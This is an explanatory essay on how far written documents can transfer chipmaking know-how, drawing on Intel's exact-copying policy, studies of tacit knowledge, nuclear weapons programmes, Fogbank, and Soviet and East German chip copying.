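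The methods for matching chambers are public, but the results are specific to each plant, so a document leaked from another plant would not contain them. Bharadwaja, Jandial and colleagues (2025) note in *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* that existing methods don't extend well to machines from different makers, so mixed equipment makes matching harder. But a very small fab with only one chamber for each step would have no chambers to match.

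Even a single chamber has to match its own past behaviour after maintenance. According to Semiconductor Engineering, fabs must match a machine again after events such as repairs and part replacements, and the most advanced plants may do it for every batch of wafers. Good records help. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an essay by a working fab engineer, includes a sample maintenance note that identifies a sticking part and lists every replacement part with its serial number. Such a note is less useful for teaching someone how to fit the part or tell when the machine has settled down. Technicians hold most of that knowledge, some of it as physical skill. For unusual machines, very few people may have it. *Semiconductor Fabs I* (2025), an earlier essay in the series, advises buyers to consider whether only a handful of the maker's specialists understand a machine.

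Vincent DeGiorgio, a risk engineer with four decades of experience, told the newsletter TechSoda that contamination is the most frequent operational failure in fabs. It can start outside the building, because other companies often manage a fab's nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen supplies, and a fault at their plant can contaminate wafers before anyone warns the fab. To trace contamination, engineers need the fab's secret records of where each wafer has been, mostly unwritten experience of what different contaminants do, and knowledge of how the pipes run, which is different in every plant.

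Connections between distant steps are more often secret, though some are common knowledge among engineers. For example, if transistors switch on at the wrong voltage in the electrical test near the end of the line, the likely cause is the thin insulating film under their gates, which only one or two machines produce. *Semiconductor Fabs III* also describes fabs that measure the result of one step and automatically adjust the next, with separate corrections for different machines and chip designs. Together, these corrections are a detailed written record of how steps affect each other, but a company would have no reason to show them to outsiders. Even the company doesn't know about some other interactions until a change in one step ruins something much later in the process.

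Engineers also have to decide which anomalies to investigate. *Semiconductor Fabs III* estimates that a fab with 1,000 machines, each reporting 250 signals once a second, would record about 1,000 terabytes a year. Nobody looks at most of it. An engineer who follows a false alarm wastes time in the wrong part of the plant, and one who dismisses a real alarm may never find the cause. A beginner could see that hundreds of readings had changed, but would not know which of them change every week without doing any harm. People hold this knowledge, and much of it is collective, because the staff of a plant develop a shared idea of what is normal there and how much noise in its results they can safely ignore.

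### Why Intel copied the paint

A chipmaker that moves a process to a new plant has every document and can send its own experts. Intel still found such moves difficult and adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!" to solve the problem.

When transistor features were about 1,500 nm across, a few experts could move a process between Intel plants with hardly any rules. They often changed the machines and recipes, and sometimes the wafer size. This began to fail at 1,000 nm. Plants that made many of their own changes to the process needed months of emergency work to improve their yields, and in effect relearned what the first plant had already learned. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998), an account from inside Intel, blames uncontrolled innovation by engineers for limiting output. At 800 nm, a reliability problem delayed a new factory by three months, and its yields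 took about a year to match those of the original plant.

From the 500 nm generation onwards, Intel told its engineers to copy everything that might affect the process, unless this was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. They copied the recipes, machines and software, and even the diameter of pipes and the number of bends in them. In a talk at Stanford, published as STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel executive said they also copied the paint, tiles and air conditioning. Many engineers hated the policy because they wanted to improve their own plants. When they asked to vote on it, the executive said he had enough votes to overrule them all.

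Intel compared the plants at four levels: the gases, power and other inputs to each machine, the result of each step, the performance of test structures on the wafer, and the finished chips. If something didn't match, engineers had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting another setting, because this might disturb something that nobody was measuring. Intel had learned that the length of a cooling hose could have catastrophic effects.

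The first two factories to use the method matched the original plant's yields from the start. Copying also made faults easier to find. When a subtle problem appeared in the chips' metal wiring, engineers only had to check the few places where the plants differed, and within a week they traced it to a typing error in a recipe.

Intel had the documents and the experts, but didn't rely on either to identify which details mattered. In his sapphire paper, Collins uses the term "unrecognised knowledge" for cases where people do something in a certain way without realising that it is important, and a visitor picks up the habit without either of them noticing. By copying everything, Intel could transfer such knowledge without first identifying it. Even so, Semiconductor Engineering reports that plants built this way once produced different results, which Intel eventually attributed to environmental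 conditions such as humidity.

Some bends in the pipes may not have mattered. Copying a pipe is cheaper than finding out whether its shape makes a difference, and the policy was partly a way to stop engineers from tinkering. Inexact copies could succeed eventually, since the 800 nm plants caught up in about a year. Those plants were also aiming for a commercial yield, which is harder to reach than a yield that produces some working chips.

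But those plants had experienced staff and a working original for comparison, and a newcomer would probably have neither. Old nodes may have the same problem, because Intel abandoned inexact copying well before the industry reached 180 nm, though the 1,500 nm experience suggests that the simplest processes are much more forgiving.

### Why people miss what they already know

Intel struggled because nobody knew in advance which details would matter. In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied how people discover such details when a new machine enters a factory. They chose two machines that a computer manufacturer had developed for its own plants. One inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other placed packaged chips on the dots. This is electronics assembly, not wafer processing, but the designers and users worked for the same company, so commercial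 secrecy between firms can't explain what they failed to tell each other.

The researchers used interviews to identify 27 problems that appeared after installation, were serious enough to repair and had a known cause. Of these, 22 had surprised both designers and users. In 15 of those 22, the information that could have prevented the problem existed while the designers were working.

In five of those 15 cases, the designers didn't have the information. For example, the chip-placing machine used a camera to find metal patterns on each board, and sometimes failed on pale yellow boards. The test samples the factory supplied all happened to be green. Factory staff knew that the colour varied and would have said so if anyone had asked.

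In the other ten cases, the designers had the information but didn't see why it mattered. For example, they knew that the factory would press chips onto small mounds of solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in the laboratory to avoid the hazardous materials rules that came with solder. In the factory, the chips' legs slid off the sides of the mounds.

The remaining seven surprises arose from later changes. In one case, engineers thinned a coating on the boards for an unrelated reason. The inspection machine's laser then shone through the coating and reflected off metal underneath, which spoiled its measurements.

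Von Hippel and Tyre doubt that more careful planning would have caught everything at a reasonable cost. A circuit board has a huge number of properties, and its colour mattered only once the designers chose a particular camera and lighting. Running the machine in the factory made it obvious that colour mattered. Most of the mismatches present from the start became apparent within a month, which is encouraging for anyone who has to learn by trial and error. In a fab, where learning cycles are slower, finding such mismatches would often take longer.

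The count covers only two machines at one company, leaves out any problem that nobody could diagnose, and relies on people judging with hindsight what they could have known. Even so, it suggests that a newcomer with complete documents would still run into unexpected problems. *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (Tyre and von Hippel, 1997) found that different settings offer different clues to a problem, so an expert may have to go to the machine to solve it.

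### How much is merely unrecorded?

The economists Cowan, David and Foray argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that people call knowledge tacit far too readily. In their view, much apparently tacit knowledge is unrecorded because it isn't worth the cost of recording. Some is already in a manual that experts have absorbed so thoroughly that they no longer mention it.

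Paul Duguid replied that documents alone aren't enough. According to *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, he argues that a reader can use a written message only if it is self-contained or if another source, a "codebook", explains it. The codebook needs explaining too. If a recipe tells a technician to wait until the chamber is stable, somebody has to define "stable", and then the terms in that definition. In practice, the definitions eventually depend on a person who already knows what to do.

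Both sides can be right about different types of tacit knowledge. In *The "codification debate" revisited*, Balconi, Pozzali and Viale (2007) argue that people can write down some types but not others. An engineer can easily record that a particular furnace runs hot, but would find it hard to write down their sense of which anomaly to pursue.

Automation has already dealt with much of the tacit knowledge that was easy to codify. Balconi's *Tacitness, codification of technological knowledge and the organisation of industry* (2002) describes a wave of codification in steel, semiconductors and machinery over the previous two decades. She found that tacit knowledge was still crucial, but that it now mainly concerned how to solve problems and interpret data. In an Intel table from *21st Century Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), the automated share of a factory rises from 5% in 1975 to 60% in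 1997, while the yield of working dies rises from 40% to 85%, even though the chips become five times larger. Under the Poisson model, defect density fell about 28-fold. Cleaner plants and better machines must account for much of the improvement, so the table can't show how much came from automation.

In a modern fab, software chooses the recipe, checks the machine's settings and can order a second measurement when a result looks suspicious. SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos* describes software that decides which chamber should receive each wafer, based partly on past yields, and puts annual spending on process control at more than $20 billion. Machine makers also write step-by-step installation guides and can advise on recipes that have worked well, though the fab's engineers still have to find one that suits their chip. A newcomer who bought a modern machine with the maker's support would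 therefore get some know-how that engineers once had to learn for themselves.

When a fab records its engineers' habits in software, it keeps their knowledge after they resign, but as a company secret. Automation can therefore make a stolen database more valuable while doing little for somebody who has only published sources. Even so, many of the recorded limits and corrections would be less useful to a thief because they apply to particular machines in a particular building.

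Recent concern about retiring workers shows that much practical knowledge is still unrecorded. Moore (2026), in *Manufacturers Risk Losing Critical Knowledge as Workforce Retires*, reports that manufacturers in general are losing decades of expertise, often without capturing it in a usable form. Chipmakers hope to use AI to store some of their own, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training*. TechSoda reports that DeGiorgio wrote an 800-page handbook for people with little or no experience of chipmaking, drawing on 1,600 pages of technical material from more than 100 contributors.

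The handbook is evidence for the economists' view, because its contributors could write down a great deal once asked. But writing it took years and the cooperation of many experts. It also concentrates on safety, protecting equipment and avoiding interruptions, which would help a newcomer keep a plant running, but it doesn't provide recipes for making chips.

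## What do nuclear weapons programmes show about unwritten knowledge?

Nuclear weapons programmes tested the limits of written knowledge on a much larger scale than Collins's laser laboratories did. Several governments put some of their best scientists and enormous budgets into building a bomb, and the Soviet Union also had a detailed description of one that worked. In 1995 the Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used this history to argue that the world could, in a qualified sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Their paper became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

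If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, the experienced people would die without having trained anyone, but their textbooks, drawings and computer programs would survive. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a country with these records and the necessary materials would still have to repeat much of the original process of invention to make the weapons again.

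### From 43 people to 3,000

In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave five lectures on the idea of an atomic bomb to the first recruits at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Most of the nuclear physics was already known. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised a colleague not to join because he thought the only hard part would be producing the nuclear explosive material, which other plants would do. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff.

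The laboratory grew partly because it decided to purify plutonium on site, and partly because of a gap in the physics. Plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples that scientists had studied earlier, so the laboratory had to abandon one of its designs. But many of the hardest problems, such as metalworking and electrical timing, were ones that the physicists had dismissed as practical details. The laboratory hired an entomologist because biologists were used to handling very small samples.

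This history shows that nuclear physics wasn't enough to build nuclear weapons, but not that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, might have filled some of the gap. The people at Los Alamos also needed some knowledge that nobody had yet, as the staff of a new fab do.

### What the designers said

The sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had the world's fastest computers and simulation programs of up to a million lines. The interviewees said that the programs still left out important physics, and that they were fairly pleased if a test's energy release came within 25% of the prediction. Knowing which approximations to trust took judgement. One designer tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but failed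 because it was "too dynamic". New recruits needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

Production needed judgement too, because some parts inevitably got small nicks and scratches. Scrapping or fully testing all of these parts would have cost too much, so the production plants asked the designers which flaws mattered. Designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, dealt with 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each type of weapon. Fab engineers make similar decisions about odd-looking wafers.

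Designers had a motive for stressing their own judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and one of their arguments was that nobody could acquire or check such judgement without tests. However, the minority who favoured a ban also thought that tacit knowledge mattered, as did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A more serious problem is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons, in which small changes can ruin the result. Larger, simpler designs are less sensitive to such changes, so the interviews are better evidence about advanced weapons than about simple ones.

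### Copies that took longer than the original

If written knowledge were enough, a country with a full description of a working bomb should have been able to build one much faster than the inventors did. MacKenzie and Spinardi collected the dates needed to check this.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Tried to copy an earlier design? | Had staff from an earlier programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
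| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No evidence of it | No weapon designers |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | No evidence of it | No |

The Soviet team's description of the American bomb came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy at Los Alamos. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, thought copying the American bomb would be safer than relying on the team's own design. Officials asked why he needed 70 people, but the job eventually took many times that number. Khariton said the team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Some of this work may have been a precaution, because stolen papers can contain mistakes or traps.

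Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Their bomb still took five years and ended up with a different design. They could list the parts but often didn't know how to make them, because nobody in the group had worked on everything. Planners in 1944 had expected an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, with over 1,000 working on the weapon.

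Pakistan seems to have had a similar experience later. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a proven design, but that Pakistan still needed several years to master part of it. One of them said that having written instructions doesn't guarantee success at the first attempt.

The French dates complicate the argument. France had no design to copy and no experienced weapon designers, yet it took no longer than Britain, which had both. This could mean that documents and a few experts save little time, because most of the practical knowledge has to be rebuilt anyway. It could equally mean that a competent national programme can rebuild that knowledge in about five years without help. Differences in money and urgency may also have affected how long each country took. The dates also include the time spent producing nuclear material, which was usually a much bigger job than designing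 the weapon.

People in later programmes also knew that a bomb was possible and which approaches had worked, so they could avoid some of the parallel efforts that the Americans had paid for. A newcomer copying an old chip process has the same advantage.

Livermore, which opened in 1952, had legal access to the documents at Los Alamos but poor relations with its staff. Its first two tests failed, its third was a disappointment, and it didn't succeed until 1955. These failures are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they seem, because Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos's designs, so they may only show that new ideas are risky. Every other country that had tested a weapon by 1995 apparently succeeded the first time, which MacKenzie and Spinardi admit counts against a strong version of their claim.

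Iraq tried to make up for missing know-how by buying advanced equipment from companies in several Western countries. Its programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money but had not produced a weapon by 1991. Its main weakness was a lack of skilled staff, though Israel also bombed its reactor in 1981 and foreign governments intercepted some of its orders.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the need for tacit knowledge is like friction, which slows things down without stopping them. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the work, they accepted that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

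*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in a CIA journal, reached a similar view. It argues that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, so the lack of it is a "show slower" and not a "show stopper". Much of the article's evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi, so it is not independent confirmation. But Dennis adds that tacit knowledge can become part of a machine. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine and learn how to operate it.

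### How the United States forgot how to make Fogbank

Fogbank, a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, is the closest thing to a real case of uninvention, because the United States had made it before and later struggled to make it again.

The United States produced Fogbank in the 1980s, then closed the plant and dismantled everything except a small pilot line. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a refurbishment programme that needed more of it. According to *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 report by the government's audit office (GAO), the NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The NNSA built a new plant, but in March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late.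 The cost overrun was $69 million, including $22 million for solving the production problems and $23 million for developing a substitute.

The new Fogbank seems to have performed poorly because it was too clean. MSDN Magazine (2016) attributes the problem to modern cleaning processes. Historic Mysteries, a popular history website, says the new processes removed an impurity that the material needed. The website is a weak source, but Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also points to an impurity in its introduction to a Los Alamos article on the recovery.

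If this account is right, the original workers had made good Fogbank without knowing why it was good, so a retired expert could not have explained it to the new team. A complete copy of the old recipe would have helped only if the team had also used the old ingredients and cleaning methods. Intel's policy of exact copying was a way to deal with unrecognised details like this.

The NNSA denies that it forgot anything. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it describes the trouble as normal for a new production line, made worse by retirements. The Center blames bad management instead, and much of the audit supports this. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and the NNSA underused its pilot line. It also put off work on an easier substitute because it had made Fogbank before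 and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of an earlier project had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

As GAO points out, the plant's late opening matches the programme's delay almost exactly, so lost knowledge may not have added much to it. The NNSA was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008, about a year after it discovered the bad batches. The episode is good evidence that an organisation can lose knowledge without noticing, but it also shows that a well-funded team can recover it fairly quickly. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament permanent, alongside changes to materials, institutions and the way people think about the weapons.

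### Newcomers who did better than expected

In the 1960s Livermore ran a secret study, the Nth Country Experiment, to find out whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon by itself. According to Nautilus, the lab chose three young physicists for their ignorance of the subject and gave them access only to unclassified information, and they produced a design.

This counts against the idea that designers need years of apprenticeship, at least for simple weapons. But the physicists had to produce only a design on paper, whereas the Soviet and British teams struggled mainly with manufacturing. The equivalent for chips would be a beginner who writes a plausible process flow from textbooks. That would be an achievement, but the beginner would still have no idea what yield the process would give.

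R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could develop the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. Kemp draws on the history of twenty countries and their work on these spinning machines, which enrich uranium. Political scientists usually reply that making things is harder than designing them, but that doesn't answer Kemp, because his study is about machines that people have to build and run. According to a passage quoted by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians are enough for a small plant, which might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014. MIT News reports Kemp's finding that existing controls on technology would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

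Kemp's few dozen people are far fewer than the thousands in MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, but the two accounts cover partly different work. Kemp's is about enriching uranium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi's is mostly about building weapons. Kemp also limits the claim to a basic machine, so it is a warning about chips made on old nodes and is much less relevant to frontier accelerators.

An example from Iran shows why practical knowledge may be a weak barrier for such a machine. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had the materials and instructions for centrifuges, but many of the machines broke apart because technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that unbalanced them. Carrigan presents this as proof of the value of tacit knowledge. But "wear gloves" is easy to write down, and the engineers discovered it themselves,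 probably after a few weeks. The failures were obvious, and the engineers could examine each broken machine separately.

Carrigan also found that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad for training, often in civilian nuclear programmes, and then brought them home. Countries that appear to have learned without help may therefore have had more practical experience than the table above suggests.

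### How well does the comparison fit a fab?

The most obvious difference is that a newcomer to chipmaking gets feedback much faster, once its plant is running. Weapon designers could run few full tests, because each was expensive and politically sensitive. A test also destroyed the nearest instruments, and several theories might fit the result. A fab can test finished wafers every few weeks or months, measure many of them partway through, and map exactly which dies failed. With six-week learning cycles, it could complete about 35 in the four years that the Soviet bomb took, while the plant in the earlier illustration needed 21 to cut its defect density a hundredfold.

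The advantage shrinks because a fab has to control hundreds of steps. Weapon makers could develop many parts separately and replace a bad one before assembly, but a chip's layers are stacked in one piece of silicon, so a fab usually can't remove and redo a bad layer. The Iranian engineers had to find one mistake in assembling one machine, whereas sweat could damage a wafer at any of several hundred steps, and the damage might not show up until the final test.

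Chipmakers can tolerate more failures than nuclear weapon makers can, which makes their task easier. Nobody can test a nuclear weapon before using it, so its makers need great confidence in every weapon they build, which is largely why they depend on judgement. A fab can test every die and discard the bad ones, even if most are bad. But the fab must still perform every step well to achieve even a low yield.

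A few nuclear bombs can change a country's position in the world, so skilled workers can make them almost by hand. A secret programme that wants a few hundred simple chips is in a similar situation, because one wafer with 1,000 small dies gives 100 working chips at a yield of 10%. But a programme that wants 10,000 frontier accelerators needs more than 4,000 wafers if each wafer holds 60 large dies and one die in 25 works. It would have to get the process working and then keep it stable across all those wafers.

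Dependence on suppliers makes a secret fab harder to build, though not always because of know-how. The Soviet Union created its own nuclear industry, but a newcomer can't easily replicate the few companies that make advanced lithography machines. A fab also keeps needing spare parts, pure chemicals and repairs, while a finished weapon needs only maintenance. But a modern chipmaking machine contains some of its maker's knowledge, as a PCR machine does, so a buyer with the maker's support has less to learn, though a clandestine buyer might get the machine without that support. Dennis makes a similar point about Libya. A Pakistani supplier reportedly promised it a complete weapons complex. If the complex had arrived, Libya would have depended on the supplier for the skills to use it.

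Experienced people are also easier to find in chipmaking than in weapon design. The United States had about fifty good weapon designers, all in secret laboratories, whereas chip engineers work in a large commercial industry and often change jobs. A newcomer to chipmaking could in principle hire some of these engineers, while a new nuclear programme could rarely hire experienced designers.

Finally, even a rough bomb is extremely dangerous, and a 1945 design would still be useful to a country that had none. Rough chips work for some purposes, such as simple controllers, but they are poor for training frontier AI models, and the standard for that keeps rising as other companies improve. The basic centrifuge is therefore the closest nuclear parallel to a simple chip on an old node, and it suggests that a small, competent team could acquire the know-how by trial and error. The Soviet or British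 programme, in which even a government with a detailed description of the product needed years of work and a very large staff, is the better parallel for frontier accelerators.

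## How far do published papers and copied documents carry a newcomer?

For an old node, public literature can give a newcomer a plausible process flow, but not a good yield. For the newest nodes, it mainly shows what the finished transistors look like. The Soviet Union and East Germany went well beyond public sources, collecting secret documents, sample chips and machines, often without the makers' consent. They usually got working chips, but years late, in small numbers and at high cost.

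### What the literature leaves out

Textbooks explain the physics and chemistry of each step, such as how quickly an insulating film grows on silicon at a given temperature. Some also include a sample process flow for a simple transistor. But they describe a typical machine, so a fab still has to find the right settings for its own machines.

Patents are more specific, but each usually covers only one step or structure. A patent has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, but the company filing it wants to cover competitors' variations too, so it often gives wide ranges, such as 300 to 500 °C. If five settings matter and each has five plausible values, there are 3,125 combinations. Engineers may need only a few dozen well-chosen experiments to find a good one, but those still use up wafers and time. Chipmakers also have a reason not to patent their recipes,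 because it is hard to prove that a competitor is using one inside a closed plant.

A company's conference paper on a new node typically gives the transistors' dimensions and performance, with cross-section images, but rarely the settings used to make them. Equipment manuals explain how to run, clean and repair a machine, and may include a starting recipe, but are little help with process integration.

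Engineers rarely publish their failures. If a company tries nine films before finding one that works, it will probably publish only the tenth, and a newcomer may spend several learning cycles repeating the nine failures. A language model trained on this literature would have the same gaps.

Published sources leave smaller gaps for old process nodes. The industry has had decades to write about them, and university cleanrooms have published complete process flows for simple transistors, so a newcomer could plan a basic chip without secret documents. At the frontier, only a few companies and their suppliers know the latest techniques, and no public source comes close to a full flow.

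A sample chip can fill some of the gaps. Engineers can cut it open and examine its layers under an electron microscope to learn their materials and dimensions. But *Constructing Socialism*, Stokes's history of East German technology, quotes the economist Joseph Berliner's 1976 warning that a chip's physical form gives no clue to the closely controlled process behind it. That is slightly too strong, because the materials rule out some processes, but a microscope can't show how the fab kept a film the same thickness on every wafer.

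### What the Soviet Union copied

The Soviet Union tried to overcome these gaps by collecting foreign documents and hardware. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, reports that the Soviets acquired about 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year for military research of all kinds. Soviet projects used about half of the hardware but only a fifth of the documents. Many of the documents may have been duplicates or irrelevant, so this difference doesn't prove that Soviet engineers learned more from hardware than from documents.

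The Soviet Union obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and early 1980s, covering every stage of production. It also bought hundreds of tons of silicon. Soviet engineers avoided several hundred person-years of development by designing their own version of an American machine for testing memory chips. The Office of the Secretary of Defense believed that the imported equipment was largely responsible for cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985. However, the Office made this claim in a paper calling for the protection of Western technology, so it had a motive to stress how much the Soviet Union had gained.

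The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor, most of them probably modelled on American ones. Where analysts could date both versions, the Soviet one appeared four to seven years after the original. Soviet memory chips were three to five years behind, or several years more if quality and production capacity were counted.

Soviet engineers adapted the designs to their own fabs rather than copying them exactly. They often split a processor into several chips that each handled a few bits. They did this even with a type of transistor for which Western companies considered splitting too inefficient. The CIA attributed this to weaknesses in Soviet manufacturing, because putting a processor on a single chip makes greater demands on the whole process.

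Splitting a processor into smaller chips reduces the silicon lost to defects. If a large die averages two random defects, the Poisson model gives a yield of 14%, so the fab has to make about seven dies for each one that works. If designers split the processor into four equal chips, each averages half a defect and 61% of them work. The fab can test the small chips and combine only the good ones, so a working processor uses as much silicon as about 1.6 of the large dies. However, the split processor is bulkier, costlier and less reliable.

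Two years later, the CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) reported that Soviet yields were still far below Western ones. It gave no percentages, but cited an estimate that Soviet chip plants could have raised their output more than tenfold with American processes and equipment. Adapting an American chip and reaching pilot production took at least three years. Low yields were also a problem for 64-kilobit memory chips (which store about 64,000 bits), although the Soviet Union had started making small runs of a 256-kilobit chip.

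Low output probably slowed Soviet learning. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet production was 100 to 1,000 times lower. Major American manufacturers attributed much of their high yield to large volumes, which quickly exposed the steps that ruined the most chips.

But a copier with modest aims could still succeed. The Soviet military put new chips into its equipment while they were still in prototype production, whereas the American military usually waited for full production. The CIA thought that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important small-scale projects, and that the shortages would affect other users.

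### East Germany and the megabit chip

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, read foreign journals, patents and company brochures. Stokes reports that after 1971 the Stasi put more effort into obtaining production know-how and machines. Tighter export controls partly explain the interest in machines, but the change also suggests that published research wasn't giving factories what they lacked. Stokes warns that the evidence is patchy, because the Stasi destroyed nearly all the files of its foreign espionage branch.

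In 1981 East Germany was having trouble with its yields of 16-kilobit memory chips. The head of its main chipmaking group visited the president of Toshiba, a Japanese electronics company that was already a business partner, to ask for help. The request was for Toshiba to let three specialists tour its chip plant and question its engineers about the yield problem, and to sell the group a machine for exposing wafers. After a long argument that almost ended the relationship, the president agreed to most of this but asked for four weeks to consider selling the machine. By early 1982, American pressure was making Toshiba pull back.

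These requests suggest that the East Germans knew what to make but needed advice on making it well. However, low yields would not have been unusual. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) cites estimates, from a model of the market for the same kind of chip, that American and Japanese companies started in 1978 with yields of only about 2%. By 1982, the estimated yield had risen to 26% for the American companies and 39% for the Japanese ones.

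High costs were a persistent problem. A report from the late 1970s, quoted by Stokes, put the cost of East German microelectronic devices at five to ten times international levels. The gap may have been smaller for 64-kilobit chips in 1985. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* (2008), a study of Stasi files, describes negotiations with a South Korean company that asked for 2.70 to 3.20 East German marks per chip, when the domestic producer charged 5.50 to 6.50. But prices in a planned economy are a poor guide to costs.

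The best-known East German chip, the U61000, stored one megabit (about a million bits). The government ordered it in 1986 and publicly presented it to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, on 12 September 1988, according to *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, a catalogue entry from the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum. Marotz (2021), writing for the DDR Museum, says the research centre in Dresden made only small quantities. Each chip would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart, which had already been in mass production for two years.

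That figure isn't enough to calculate the yield. If wafers had cost the same in both places and the Western yield had been 60%, a hundredfold difference in cost per chip would imply an East German yield of 0.6%. But the East German yield may have been much higher, because a research centre that makes few chips has to spread the cost of its building and machines over those few.

How far behind East Germany was therefore depends on the measure. In 1977 the ruling party's Central Committee learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics. Judged only by when it had a working chip, East Germany had nearly caught up by 1988, after spending about 20 billion marks on microelectronics research in eight years. But it could not make the chip at a reasonable cost. Zatlin concludes that even the Stasi's greatest successes, which included obtaining secret chip designs from Toshiba,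 didn't help East Germany narrow the gap because its industry couldn't use them.

### How much chipmakers learned from each other

Soviet and East German engineers were largely cut off from an industry whose members constantly learned from each other. Irwin and Klenow measured this learning with quarterly data on average prices and 32 companies' shipments of DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip. The data ran from 1974 to 1992 and covered seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits.

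The two economists had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices. In their model, a company with a larger market share charges more above its costs, because it gains more from keeping prices high. The formula is

c = P × (1 − s / 1.8)

where c is the company's cost of making one more chip, P is the market price and s is the company's market share. The number 1.8 reflects how strongly buyers respond to prices. A company with 18% of the market would have a cost equal to 90% of the price. Strictly, c is the cost after subtracting what the company expects to save later because of the experience it gains from making the chip.

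Irwin and Klenow then looked at how this cost fell as companies gained experience. They counted a company's experience as all of its own past output plus a fraction of everybody else's. The best-fitting fraction averaged 0.28 for companies in the same country and 0.32 for foreign ones, so a company learned over three times as much from making a chip itself as from another company making one. On average, costs fell by 20% each time a company's total experience doubled.

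Learning from others, which economists call a spillover, still mattered a great deal. The rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one company, so in total it contributed more to that company's experience than the company's own production did. Spillovers also seemed as strong between countries as within them.

The 20% figure is less certain for newer chips. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as experience, the estimated fall per doubling stayed near 20% for the older generations but ranged from 1% to over 30% for the three newest. A later DRAM study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found less learning after accounting for companies making several products at once, and more learning early in a chip's life. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) studied a different memory chip, the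 EPROM, and also found significant spillovers, though companies learned mainly from their own production.

These studies differ on whether experience with one generation helps with the next. Gruber found that it generally did, but Irwin and Klenow found a substantial effect in only two of seven cases. Irwin and Klenow also noted that seven companies successfully entered at the 64-kilobit generation without having made DRAM before. This is encouraging for newcomers, although a company that is new to DRAM may have years of experience with other chips.

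The spillover data don't identify how know-how travelled between companies, so we can't conclude from them that it travels easily. Companies may have learned from publications, joint ventures, conversations between engineers or hires from other companies. Irwin and Klenow checked whether joint-venture partners learned more from each other than other companies did, but the results were too imprecise to tell. An isolated plant might have access only to the publications.

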